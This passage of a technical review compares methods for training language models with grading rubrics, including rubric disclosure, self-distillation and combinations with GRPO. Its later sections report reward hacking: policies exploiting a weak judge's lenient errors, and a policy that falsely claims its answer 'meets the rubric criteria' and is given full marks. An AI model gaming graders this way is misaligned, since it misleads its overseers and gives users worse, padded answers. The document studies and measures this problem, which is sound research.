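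It isn't clear why the results conflict, but the type of reward may matter. Liao and colleagues use rewards of 0 or 1, so a single assisted success among failures can dominate an update, whereas rubric scores usually differ by degrees. RuscaRL also withdraws the help after a fifth of training, perhaps before the errors have built up enough to cause a collapse. However, when *RISE-RL* (2026) reran the method, the reward fell abruptly at this point.

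### How much the rubric helped

Zhou and colleagues trained on the 4,500 HealthBench prompts outside their test set, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and scored the medical tests with GPT-4.1. None of the policies had the rubric during testing. The arm with an always-visible rubric included every criterion in every training prompt, and did not vary the criteria within a group or withdraw them during training.

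| Model and test | Untrained | Rubric hidden | Always shown | Shown, then withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HealthBench-500 | 23.4 | 52.0 | 36.8 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LLMEval-Med | 48.0 | 56.5 | 56.1 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, WritingBench | 45.2 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base model), HealthBench-500 | 8.5 | 42.0 | 21.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base model), MedQA | 55.3 | 48.2 | 60.3 | 58.2 |

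In the first row, hidden-rubric training accounts for 28.6 of the 33 points gained. Showing the rubric for a short time added 4.4 points, while showing it throughout training lowered the score by 15.2. Brief disclosure helped two newer models more, adding 6.9 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 7.8 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. This is some evidence against the idea that only weak models need the help.

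The 4.4-point difference is much larger than the reported standard deviations, which are all below one point for this comparison. But those deviations seem to come from repeated testing of the same trained models, and results could vary more across training runs. The choice of judge also had a larger effect than withdrawing the rubric. With a faster, lighter judge, RuscaRL scored only 48.9. And because the training and test rubrics come from the same benchmark, some of the improvement in every trained model may come from familiarity with how the benchmark's criteria are usually worded.

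Showing the rubric throughout training did much worse than hiding it only on HealthBench-500 and WritingBench, where the model has to decide for itself what to include. On LLMEval-Med, it nearly matched hidden-rubric training. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, the base model did far better when trained with the rubric always visible, apparently because hidden-rubric training had made it worse at multiple-choice questions.

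Zhou and colleagues also tried training the policy to imitate GPT-4.1's responses before applying reinforcement learning. On HealthBench-500, RuscaRL's advantage over a hidden rubric shrank to 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and for the base model the hidden rubric scored 1.1 points higher. GPT-4.1 had the rubric when it wrote those responses, so even the policy trained with a hidden rubric had learned from the criteria indirectly. If a developer already has good examples for the model to imitate, disclosing the criteria during reinforcement learning may add very little.

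Zhou and colleagues call the problem RuscaRL addresses the "exploration bottleneck", and their results suggest that it does help the model explore, not just learn the same things faster. After RuscaRL, 321 test responses were more than twice as likely per token under the trained model as under the original, compared with 45 after hidden-rubric training. RuscaRL also did better when they took the best of 2,048 responses to each prompt, which is hard to explain if it had only made familiar good responses more frequent. However, novel responses weren't always better, since the one with the second-largest shift in likelihood scored no higher than the original model's.

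If seeing an incomplete list makes a policy write to that list, as the argument about forty properties suggests, then removing criteria from the training rubrics should hurt RuscaRL more than hidden-rubric training. Zhou and colleagues deleted half the criteria at random, and the score fell from 56.4 to 48.1 with RuscaRL and from 52.0 to 43.2 with the rubric hidden. The losses are almost the same, so briefly showing the policy an incomplete list did not make it noticeably narrower. This result weakens the case for hiding the rubric completely, although the gaps in real rubrics are less random and the result doesn't apply to a list that stays in view.

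### Why permanent disclosure worked for puzzles

Zhou and colleagues label their always-shown arm "MeRF", after the method of Zhang and colleagues. The method beats ordinary training by 0.12 in one paper and loses to it by 15 points in the other, most likely because the two versions show the model very different things.

A model that has read the scoring rules for knights and knaves still has to solve the puzzle, as it must in the test. But a model that can see the fever rubric earns full marks by turning three criteria into three sentences. If it trains this way throughout, it gets plenty of practice at expanding a list into prose but little at remembering what belongs on the list, which is the only one of the two skills users will ask for.

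The conditioning gap fits this account. Zhang and colleagues found that putting the rules back into the test prompt improved the MeRF model's accuracy by only about 2%, whereas the gap in the fever example is half of all the available marks.

This explanation is an interpretation. Neither paper compares general scoring rules with prompt-specific criteria on the same questions. The experiments also differ in task, reward and the amount of text added to the prompt.

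The closest thing to a controlled test used mathematics and science questions. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) varied how much a hint revealed, and gave the hint only when the model had failed a question on every attempt. Abstract cues that named the required knowledge worked best, followed by the first quarter of a worked solution, then an explanation of why the answer was correct. Giving the answer itself worked worst, because the model often learned to repeat it, which earned full reward in training but was useless in the test.

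Their results also suggest that even an abstract hint can do harm if the model gets it too often. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 56.9% after ordinary GRPO. Adding hints only for questions the model had failed on every attempt raised the score to 58.0%, but adding them for every question lowered it to 53.1%.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to measure the difference between a useful hint and a giveaway. They define the reliance of a correct solution as

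reliance = log(probability of the solution with the hint) − log(probability without it)

and average this over the correct solutions that the model finds with the hint. They then prove that

success rate without the hint ≥ (success rate with the hint) × e^(−reliance)

If the model solves 80% of attempts with a hint and the average reliance is 0.2, it must already solve at least 65% without it. If the reliance is 5, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 0.5%. The true rate could be higher, but the formula no longer gives a reason to expect that. In the paper's example, which uses a quadratic expression, "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests something the model might have thought of itself, while a hint that writes out the factors does the important step for it.

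Xia and colleagues developed this measure of reliance for hints in mathematics, but it applies fairly naturally to grading criteria. A correct solution to a knights-and-knaves puzzle is presumably about as likely whether or not the model sees the criteria, so its reliance is low. A response about fever in young babies may be far more likely when a criterion has just stated the medical rule.

A result from Zhang, Hu and colleagues complicates the idea that general text is safe to show and specific text isn't. They had GPT-5.5 write strategies for six types of task in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. One strategy, for examining an object in good light, was to carry it to the desk lamp before switching the lamp on. Each strategy applied to a whole class of tasks and did not solve any particular one. They always tested the trained model without the strategies.

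The student model succeeded on 93.9% of tasks when the teacher kept revising the strategies and at most half the groups received them, compared with 86.7% under ordinary reinforcement learning. When every group received them, success fell to 86.0%. A fixed set of skills from earlier work, not adapted to this student, gave 78.6%. General advice therefore didn't help if the model never practised without it, and the fixed skills led to worse results than ordinary reinforcement learning.

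A strategy gives the model part of its plan, even if it applies to a hundred different tasks, whereas the scoring rules for the puzzles contain no part of the solution. The important distinction may therefore be whether the disclosed text supplies something the model will later have to work out alone. On this view, a developer could safely leave "follow the requested format" in the training prompt, would have to remove "any fever in a baby under three months needs a doctor", and should be cautious about "list the warning signs that call for a doctor". The last criterion applies to thousands of medical questions, but thinking of it unprompted is a large part of what a good answer requires.

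Researchers could settle much of this with a fairly simple experiment. They would train two copies of the same model on the same medical prompts, showing one only the general criteria and the other only the specific ones, and then test both without any criteria. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report such a comparison.

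## The case for showing the rubric only to a teacher copy

A developer who puts the rubric in the training prompt has to decide when to remove it, and Zhou and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on the timing. Self-distillation avoids this decision because only the teacher copy of the model gets the rubric. The policy, called the student, writes a response from the user's prompt alone. The teacher then computes next-token probabilities at every point in that response, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

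Suppose the student has told the parent of a feverish child to offer plenty of fluids. Its most likely next sentence is about rest. The teacher has the criterion about babies under three months in its context, so it gives a higher probability than the student does to "If", which could begin a warning about young babies. Training makes the student a little more likely to write "If". Once the student sometimes writes it, the teacher's probabilities can guide the words that follow, whereas GRPO provides no such guidance until the student has written a warning.

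### Where the idea comes from

*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) traces the idea to Vapnik and Vashist, who proposed "learning using privileged information" in 2009. For example, a program that learns to find tumours in scans could train with pathologists' reports, even though a new patient's scan comes without one. In 2015, Lopez-Paz and colleagues connected it with distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities.

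Distillation normally needs a second, stronger model as the teacher. In early 2026, Zhao and colleagues replaced that model with a copy of the student that had a reference answer in its context, in a method called on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). "On-policy" means the student trains on text it wrote itself, so the corrections apply to the kind of text it produces. A related method by Hübotter and colleagues, SDPO, gives the copy feedback on the student's attempt, such as failed tests, error messages or a judge's critique.

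These methods suited mathematics and programming well. Bablani and colleagues call a correct answer "hard" privileged information, because a teacher that has it will reject almost any response that ends differently. A rubric is "soft" because many responses can satisfy it. It therefore wasn't obvious that showing the teacher a rubric would change its predictions enough for the student to learn from them.

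### How Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation works

Rezaei and colleagues use the rubric in place of the reference answer. Their method, Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation (RGSD), repeats the same steps for each training prompt:

1. The student writes one response from the prompt alone.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, takes in the prompt, the rubric and the student's response. At each position it assigns probabilities to the next token, but it never writes a response of its own.
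3. The program measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are and adjusts the student to reduce the difference.

The teacher's input lists the criteria without their weights, so it doesn't show which ones matter most. It ends with an instruction to address the criteria "naturally without explicitly referencing them".

The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two. If p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities at one position, and m = (p_T + p_S) / 2, then

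D = ½ KL(p_T, m) + ½ KL(p_S, m)

where KL(p, m) is the sum of p × log(p / m) over the possible next tokens. Suppose the student gives "If" a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.3. Treating all other tokens as a single alternative, D is about 0.03. Where the two models agree, D is zero. The loss is the average of D over the response, after clipping large values so that a few extreme disagreements don't dominate.

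For models that write out their reasoning before answering, RGSD computes the loss only on the final answer. The teacher's reasoning often refers to the criteria despite the instruction not to, and a student trained on it would learn to refer to criteria it doesn't have. Leaving out the reasoning discards about 70% of the tokens, but it improved scores by 2 to 4 points in tests on two Qwen3-Thinking models. In the larger model's test, the teacher had a reference response, so only the smaller model's result applies directly to rubrics.

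### Training without a judge

One argument for RGSD is that it gives the student more feedback than GRPO does. A 500-token response gets 500 sets of target probabilities instead of a single number. Rezaei and colleagues cite work by the company Thinking Machines in which distillation matched a model trained by reinforcement learning in roughly a seventh to a tenth of the steps. However, the teacher in that work was a stronger model than the student, while RGSD's teacher has no advantage except the rubric.

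RGSD also needs no judge during training. With 16 responses per prompt and five passes through the data, GRPO made about a million judge calls for the medical prompts and 1.6 million for the science prompts. Removing the judge saves money and prevents the student from raising its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

An audit of medical claims suggests that this matters. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract the factual claims from responses to 300 HealthBench prompts and check them against its own knowledge, without a web search. The starting model, Qwen-2.5-7B, made about 16 claims per response, of which 31% were false. By the last audited checkpoint, the model trained with GRPO made 38 claims per response, of which 45% were false, while the model trained with RGSD made 26 claims, of which 35% were false.

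Both methods look worse when the starting figures are subtracted. About 55% of the claims that GRPO added were false, as were about 42% of those that RGSD added. RGSD's result is perhaps to be expected, since its teacher is just the original model with instructions to cover more topics.

Finally, the student never reads the rubric, so it can't learn merely to expand a visible list. But it imitates a teacher that does see the rubric, which creates a separate risk of teacher leakage.

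### Results against GRPO

Rezaei and colleagues trained four Qwen models on medical and science prompts from RubricHub, a large collection of prompts with rubrics. They tested each model on 300 held-out RubricHub prompts and 300 prompts from an outside benchmark (HealthBench for medicine and ResearchQA for science). GPT-4o-mini judged responses during GRPO, and the stronger GPT-5.4 scored the final responses.

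RGSD gained an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science across the four models and both tests, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Most configurations had only one training run, and three runs of one configuration varied by about 0.4 points, so the two methods are essentially tied.

Each method won eight of the sixteen comparisons, but GRPO won seven of the eight with the older Qwen-2.5 models, while RGSD won seven of the eight with the Qwen3-Thinking models. GRPO also did better on HealthBench, gaining an average of 4.8 points to RGSD's 3.4. RGSD's lead in medicine therefore comes entirely from the held-out RubricHub prompts, which resemble the training data more closely.

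GRPO compared better with RGSD when a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, replaced GPT-4o-mini in training. Its best score with Qwen-2.5-7B rose to 36.7 in medicine, almost level with RGSD's 36.8, and reached 39.2 in science, well above RGSD's 35.9. GRPO's responses were still longer, at about 1,200 tokens, compared with RGSD's 700 in medicine and 900 in science. Rezaei and colleagues therefore recommend RGSD when a good judge is unavailable or too expensive, and don't present it as a general replacement for GRPO.

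Bablani and colleagues report a clearer win. They trained three models on 2,000 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 2,500 others. GPT-4.1 was both the judge in GRPO training and the final evaluator. The table gives the scores out of 100, using the best version of each kind of distillation.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Teacher with reference answer | Teacher with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
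| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16.9 | 19.3 | 17.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 26.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.1 | 11.6 | 13.4 | 21.3 |

GRPO is the weak point here, since it improved one model by 2.4 points and did not improve the other two. Zhou and colleagues' ordinary hidden-rubric training improved the same Qwen2.5-7B model by 28.6 points on HealthBench prompts, also with GPT-4.1 as the evaluator. They used more than twice as many training prompts and a different training judge, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the difference is so large that the GRPO results in the table probably reflect this particular run more than GRPO in general.

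### How much of the gap reaches the student

RGSD can transfer only behaviour that the teacher shows when it has the rubric, so Rezaei and colleagues measured the conditioning gap for every model before training. The gaps ranged from 31 to 46 points. The table compares these gaps with the gains on held-out RubricHub prompts.

| Model | Medical gap | RGSD gain | GRPO gain | Science gap | RGSD gain | GRPO gain |
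|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 44.0 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 31.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.0 | 11.9 | 10.4 | 35.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 46.2 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 35.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 43.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 32.1 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Average | 44.6 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 33.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

The gaps come from GPT-5.4-mini's scores for responses to 4,000 training prompts, while the gains in the main results come from the stricter GPT-5.4's scores for responses to the 300 held-out prompts. Untrained Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, scores 33.0 on medical prompts in the gap measurement and 25.1 in the main results. The gaps and gains can still be compared roughly, because each is a difference between scores from the same judge.

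On that basis, Rezaei and colleagues estimate that RGSD recovers about 20% of the gap in medicine and 11% in science. The same calculation for GRPO gives about 16% and 9%. These percentages are rough. If the stricter judge had found a medical gap of 35 points, for example, RGSD's share would be 25%. The gains are also slightly inflated, because each run's checkpoint was the one that scored best on these same held-out prompts.

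Still, at least three quarters of the benefit of having the rubric probably doesn't reach the student. Some of that benefit never could, and some arguably shouldn't. One training prompt asks, "What disease is caused by a long-term lack of vitamin B1?" The answer is beriberi, but the rubric has 23 criteria, one of which requires at least four symptoms for each of two forms of the disease, all as separate bullet points. A science rubric requires the exact term "chelate ring". A teacher with these criteria can meet them easily, but a student can't infer most of them from the question, and the person asking about vitamin B1 may not want them met.

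Rezaei and colleagues suggest using the conditioning gap as a low-compute test of whether RGSD is worth trying, since both the gap and the gains were larger in medicine than in science. Two domains are not much evidence, and within medicine, the model with the largest gap had the smallest gain. A large gap may mean that the model can do much better with a little prompting, or that the rubric includes criteria nobody could guess.

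### Why a rubric makes a better teacher than an answer

In two separate comparisons, showing the teacher the rubric worked better than showing it a reference answer, although a reference answer looks more informative than a list of criteria. Rezaei and colleagues used a reference response that the same model had written with the rubric in view. The student's best medical score was 25.3 with that response and 27.4 with the rubric itself for Qwen-2.5-3B, and 34.0 and 36.8 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Bablani and colleagues used the benchmark's own reference answers, and the rubric gave better results with all three models. It also gave a higher score on ResearchQA, 66.6 compared with 64.2.

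Bablani and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. They tested it on an untrained model by measuring how much each kind of information changed the teacher's next-token probabilities, leaving out the first and last tenths of each response.

| Teacher's extra information | Change on the student's own response | Change on the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 0.326 | 0.313 |
| Reference answer | 0.189 | 1.666 |

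Showing the teacher a reference answer greatly helps it predict how that answer continues, but helps much less with how a different answer should continue. The student's response soon diverges from the reference, and after that the teacher has little to add. A rubric applies about equally well to both texts, so it provides a stronger signal on the student's own responses, which are what the student trains on.

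If this is right, the rubric's advantage should disappear when the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, and it did. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rubric teacher's score fell from 21.5 to 15.4, below the untrained model's 16.9 and no better than the reference teacher's 15.6. Ordinary fine-tuning on responses that the model wrote with access to the rubric left the score unchanged at 16.9.

This seems to conflict with RuscaRL, which also trains a model on responses it wrote while it could see the rubric. The difference is probably that RuscaRL trains the model to copy only the better responses, while fine-tuning trains it to copy all of them.

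### When the rubric is missing, wrong or too hard to follow

RGSD assumes that every prompt has a good rubric and that the teacher can follow it. Other methods relax one or both assumptions. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* presents Rubric-Conditioned Self-Distillation (RCSD), which trains a second model to write the rubrics. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to individual users in a method called GRASP. *RISED* (Wang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents, whose tasks came without rubrics.

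| Method | What the teacher gets besides the prompt | Protection against a bad teacher | Judge's role in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGSD | The prompt's rubric | None, beyond ignoring its reasoning | None |
| RCSD | A rubric from a trained rubric writer | None | None |
| GRASP | What this user wants covered, and why | Drops prompts on which the teacher fails a test | Runs the test once, beforehand |
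| RISED | Good behaviours found in the agent's attempts | Leaves out bad behaviours | Labels every attempt |

RCSD trains its rubric writer by self-distillation too. A teacher with the reference answer guides a student that has only the question, until the student can write a plausible rubric without the answer. In the second stage, the teacher that guides the main model sees these rubrics. Qwen3-8B's average score on six science and reasoning tests rose from 65.9 to 70.6. It scored 69.6 with GRPO using rubrics and 69.7 with a teacher that had a reference answer.

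In the most revealing experiment, the teacher received a rubric from a different question, chosen at random. The average score was still 70.0, so an irrelevant rubric produced about 87% of the improvement. A rubric might not matter much on three of the six tests, which have short, checkable answers, but the random rubric also produced about 92% of the improvement on the three tests that use rubrics for scoring.

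*Rethinking Reward Supervision* suggests that the teacher may have used the reference answer to correct for the bad rubric, but according to the method description, the second-stage teacher gets only the question and the rubric. A simpler explanation is that any list of scientific criteria makes the teacher more careful and thorough, and the student mostly learns this general manner. If so, very little of the improvement depends on passing on the criteria for each question.

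GRASP gave the opposite result. Each question in its training data comes with a record of the user's past questions and a short list of aspects the user wants covered. The student gets the question and the record, while the teacher also gets the aspects, the reasons they matter and the user's elaboration of the question. In one example from the test set, the user asks whether eating bone marrow is forbidden and wants the answer to cover whether it counts as blood and what the Tanakh says about it.

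With the right aspects, GRASP improved all four models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.6, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model with the same access to the user's past questions. When Qiu and colleagues shuffled the aspects among questions, its score fell to 42.5, and the other three models also fell to or below their untrained scores. Here, essentially the whole gain came from the specific content of the aspects.

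The two results are compatible if criteria overlap more between questions in one task than in the other. Good answers to science questions often show the steps and check the units, so even the wrong rubric gives useful guidance. But what one person wants to know about bone marrow is unrelated to what another wants from a film recommendation. RGSD's medical rubrics probably fall in between, but Rezaei and colleagues did not test shuffled rubrics, so nobody knows how much of RGSD's gain comes from generic thoroughness.

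A teacher may also have the right rubric and fail to use it. Before training, GRASP has each teacher write one response to each prompt while shown the rubric's aspects, and a judge scores how well the response covers them. A prompt stays in the training set only if the response covers every aspect. The weakest teacher, Gemma2-9B, met this standard on 37% of prompts, and the strongest, Qwen3-4B, on 81%. Training on the smaller, filtered set improved results for all four models, most of all for Gemma. But the filter checks only coverage, so a response that covers every aspect with false claims would pass.

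RISED has to create its own criteria. Its agents do simulated household chores, shop online and query databases, earning reward for completing the task. A judge labels each attempt with behaviours from a fixed list, such as revising a plan after a failure or repeating an action that has already failed. The teacher gets descriptions of the most frequent good behaviours from the attempt and from other attempts at the same task. Adding bad behaviours to the teacher's context made the results worse.

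When bad behaviours are more common than good ones in an environment, RISED adds the three most frequent bad ones to the next training prompts as patterns to avoid. Both the teacher and the student get this list, so the principle that the student never reads the criteria no longer holds during training. RISED also still uses a judge.

### Keeping both the teacher and the reward

RISED uses the teacher alongside GRPO, which makes sense because the two fail in different cases. In one of its runs, 63% of the groups had identical rewards and so gave GRPO no training signal, but a teacher could still supply a target for each token. Qwen2.5-3B completed 54.2% of test tasks after RISED and 48.4% after ordinary GRPO. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 58.5% and 51.6%. Some of the gain comes from a separate part of RISED that chooses which attempts to train on. Adding a teacher to GRPO without that selection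 gave 51.4% for Qwen2.5-3B and 57.4% for Qwen3-4B.

*CriPO* (2026) also keeps GRPO as the main method and uses the teacher only for targeted corrections. Its stated reasons are that distillation alone can leak the teacher's information and make the student's output too uniform.

*RELAY* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for combining distillation with GRPO. It trained two small Qwen3 models on medical and science prompts, using Qwen3.8-27B as the judge for GRPO and GPT-5.1 for the final scores. The distillation-only version used a frozen teacher that was given the rubric, much like RGSD.

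| Model and test | Untrained | Distillation only | GRPO only | RELAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, medical | 34.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 47.8 | 49.3 | 52.8 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HealthBench | 21.9 | 18.8 | 23.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, medical | 48.6 | 56.1 | 58.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 62.6 | 63.3 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.5 | 42.6 |

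Distillation alone scored below GRPO in every comparison and made both models worse on HealthBench. Its scores peaked fairly early in training and then declined. These results are less favourable to distillation than anything Rezaei and colleagues found. The stronger judge may be part of the reason, since GRPO also scored above RGSD in science under a better judge. Zheng and colleagues trained each configuration only once, but the pattern holds for both models.

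RELAY starts with GRPO and the teacher together. The teacher supervises only responses that beat their group's average and low-scoring ones from which GRPO would learn nothing. These contain about half of the tokens. When the student stops getting noticeably closer to the teacher, RELAY removes the teacher and continues with GRPO alone.

The student stops getting closer long before it matches the teacher. For the smaller model on medical prompts, its divergence from the teacher fell by about two thirds in the first 150 steps and then levelled off. At step 140, the student scored 40.4, while the teacher scored 90.5 when it wrote its own responses with the rubric. At the end of this phase, their most likely next tokens still differed at 56% of positions. A falling distillation loss is therefore poor evidence that the student has learned most of what the rubric offers.

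Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the teacher was still useful after step 200. From that checkpoint, they continued one run without the teacher and others with it. By steps 360 to 390, the run without the teacher had gained 5.1 points and the run that kept it at full strength had gained 2.9. Weakening the teacher or replacing it with a newer copy of the student gave results in between. Removing the teacher partway through training resembles RuscaRL's early withdrawal of the rubric, although RELAY's student never had the rubric in its prompt.

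## The case that hiding the criteria is not enough

Some researchers think it matters less than it seems whether the rubric's text is hidden from the policy, shown to it for a while or shown only to a teacher. A policy that never reads the criteria still gets a score for every response, and over thousands of updates those scores reveal what the judge accepts. A capable model may also guess the criteria from the task.

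Suppose the judge gives credit to any response that tells the parent to "watch for warning signs", even if it doesn't list any. GRPO will then make that phrase more likely, even though the criterion is hidden from the policy.

### A policy that never saw its rubric

The most detailed evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, whose policy received only the user's message. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each domain, they did one run with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the responses against the same rubrics.

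Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors came from grading too leniently. In science, it wrongly gave credit on about 20% of all criteria and wrongly withheld credit on about 4%.

To find out whether the policy was learning to use these errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge accepted at one checkpoint but had rejected 25 steps earlier. They defined

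exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count as rejected, so the measure is conservative.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the judge was mostly counting new progress that no panel member could find. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better when trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge. Their rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

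Part of this rise in the exploitation rate may occur even if the policy has learned nothing about the judge. A policy's responses vary from one sample to the next, so some criteria will pass at one checkpoint after failing at the last purely by chance. Early in training, real improvements outnumber these chance passes. As real improvements become rarer, chance passes and judging errors make up more of the newly credited criteria, and the exploitation rate rises.

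Other results are harder to explain this way. The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so the policy must have been moving toward responses that this judge overrated. Training with the weak judge also led to a decline on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics and a different grader. The score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9 and stayed close to that. The paper puts the weak-judge run's loss at 25% of its earlier gain, though its own scores give about 19%.

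The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each grader with medical and science experts on a separate set of responses, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. Panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, the strong training judge about 80, and the weak judge about 75. On this evidence, the panel was no better than the strong judge, and it probably rejected some credits that were deserved. Each configuration also had only one training run.

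### Mistakes that work on any prompt

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 incorrect credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three main types. The examples in the table apply these types to the fever rubric.

| The judge's mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | The response lists warning signs but doesn't say to see a doctor at once |
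| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The response advises "extra care" with young babies, and the judge infers the three-month rule |
| Accepts something related but less precise | 29.4% | The response suggests keeping the child comfortable, and the judge counts this as rest and fluids |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. None of the mistakes depends on the details of a particular rubric. A policy can learn from the rewards to mention a topic without committing to a specific claim, which is likely to earn it some undeserved credit on nearly any medical prompt.

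### Detecting the problem without a better judge

A developer who could afford three frontier judges at every checkpoint might not be training with a weak one. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper diagnostic, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its context. The program then calculates how likely the policy finds each response with the rubric and without it:

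Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

If the average log-probability is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, Δ is −0.4. A Δ near zero means that the policy is already fairly likely to write from the prompt alone what it would write with the rubric in view. Δ is closely related to the reliance that Xia and colleagues defined for hints in mathematics, but with the sign reversed and averaged per token.

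Within each of the four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. High correlations are easy to get when two quantities both drift upward during training, so the turning points are better evidence. With the weak judge, Δ peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and then levelled off or fell. The weak judge's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it never indicated that training should stop. In the medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the peak of Δ would have been slightly better than stopping at the peak of the training reward, losing at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score rather than 0.45 to 1.81.

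A more serious limitation is that the diagnostic can't detect a fault in the rubric itself, because it measures how closely the policy's ordinary responses resemble its responses to the rubric. With the strong judge, Δ kept improving until the end of training, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model to the trained one.

### When the judge is right and the response is worse

On 500 medical prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model with the one trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Its ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows:

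| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding something, such as a false statement. Listing every way an answer about fever could be misleading or bloated is much harder than listing what a good one should mention. The policy learned what the rubrics rewarded without seeing them, and its average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

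The 78.4% figure needs some caution because the instructions for judging without a rubric weren't neutral. Judges had to pay special attention to false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The effect was also much weaker on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and more of the weight penalised faults. The overall rating there fell by only 0.24.

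The result also depends on the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3 models and two other judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna. Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine (66% and 94% of pairs) and almost always preferred the trained model in writing. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so a developer who relied on a single judge could have reached either conclusion.

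### A policy that claimed to meet the rubric

A judge's weaknesses can lead to much stranger responses. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a small model for rubric-based reinforcement learning. In one, the student imitated complete answers by a larger teacher. In the other, the student wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, much as in RGSD but with a stronger teacher. In both cases, only the teacher had the rubric.

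After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science prompts, a search for phrases that mentioned the rubric or praised the response's correctness, structure or length flagged 75.2% of the first student's responses and 1.7% of the second's. One prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The first student claimed that its response contained the derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave it full marks. The second student's response included actual formulas and scored 0.648.

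Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, telling it to quote supporting text and give no credit for such claims alone. The first student's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The false claims had also weakened the training signal. In 41.2% of the first student's groups, all eight responses had full rubric credit, so there were no differences in rubric scores for GRPO to use.

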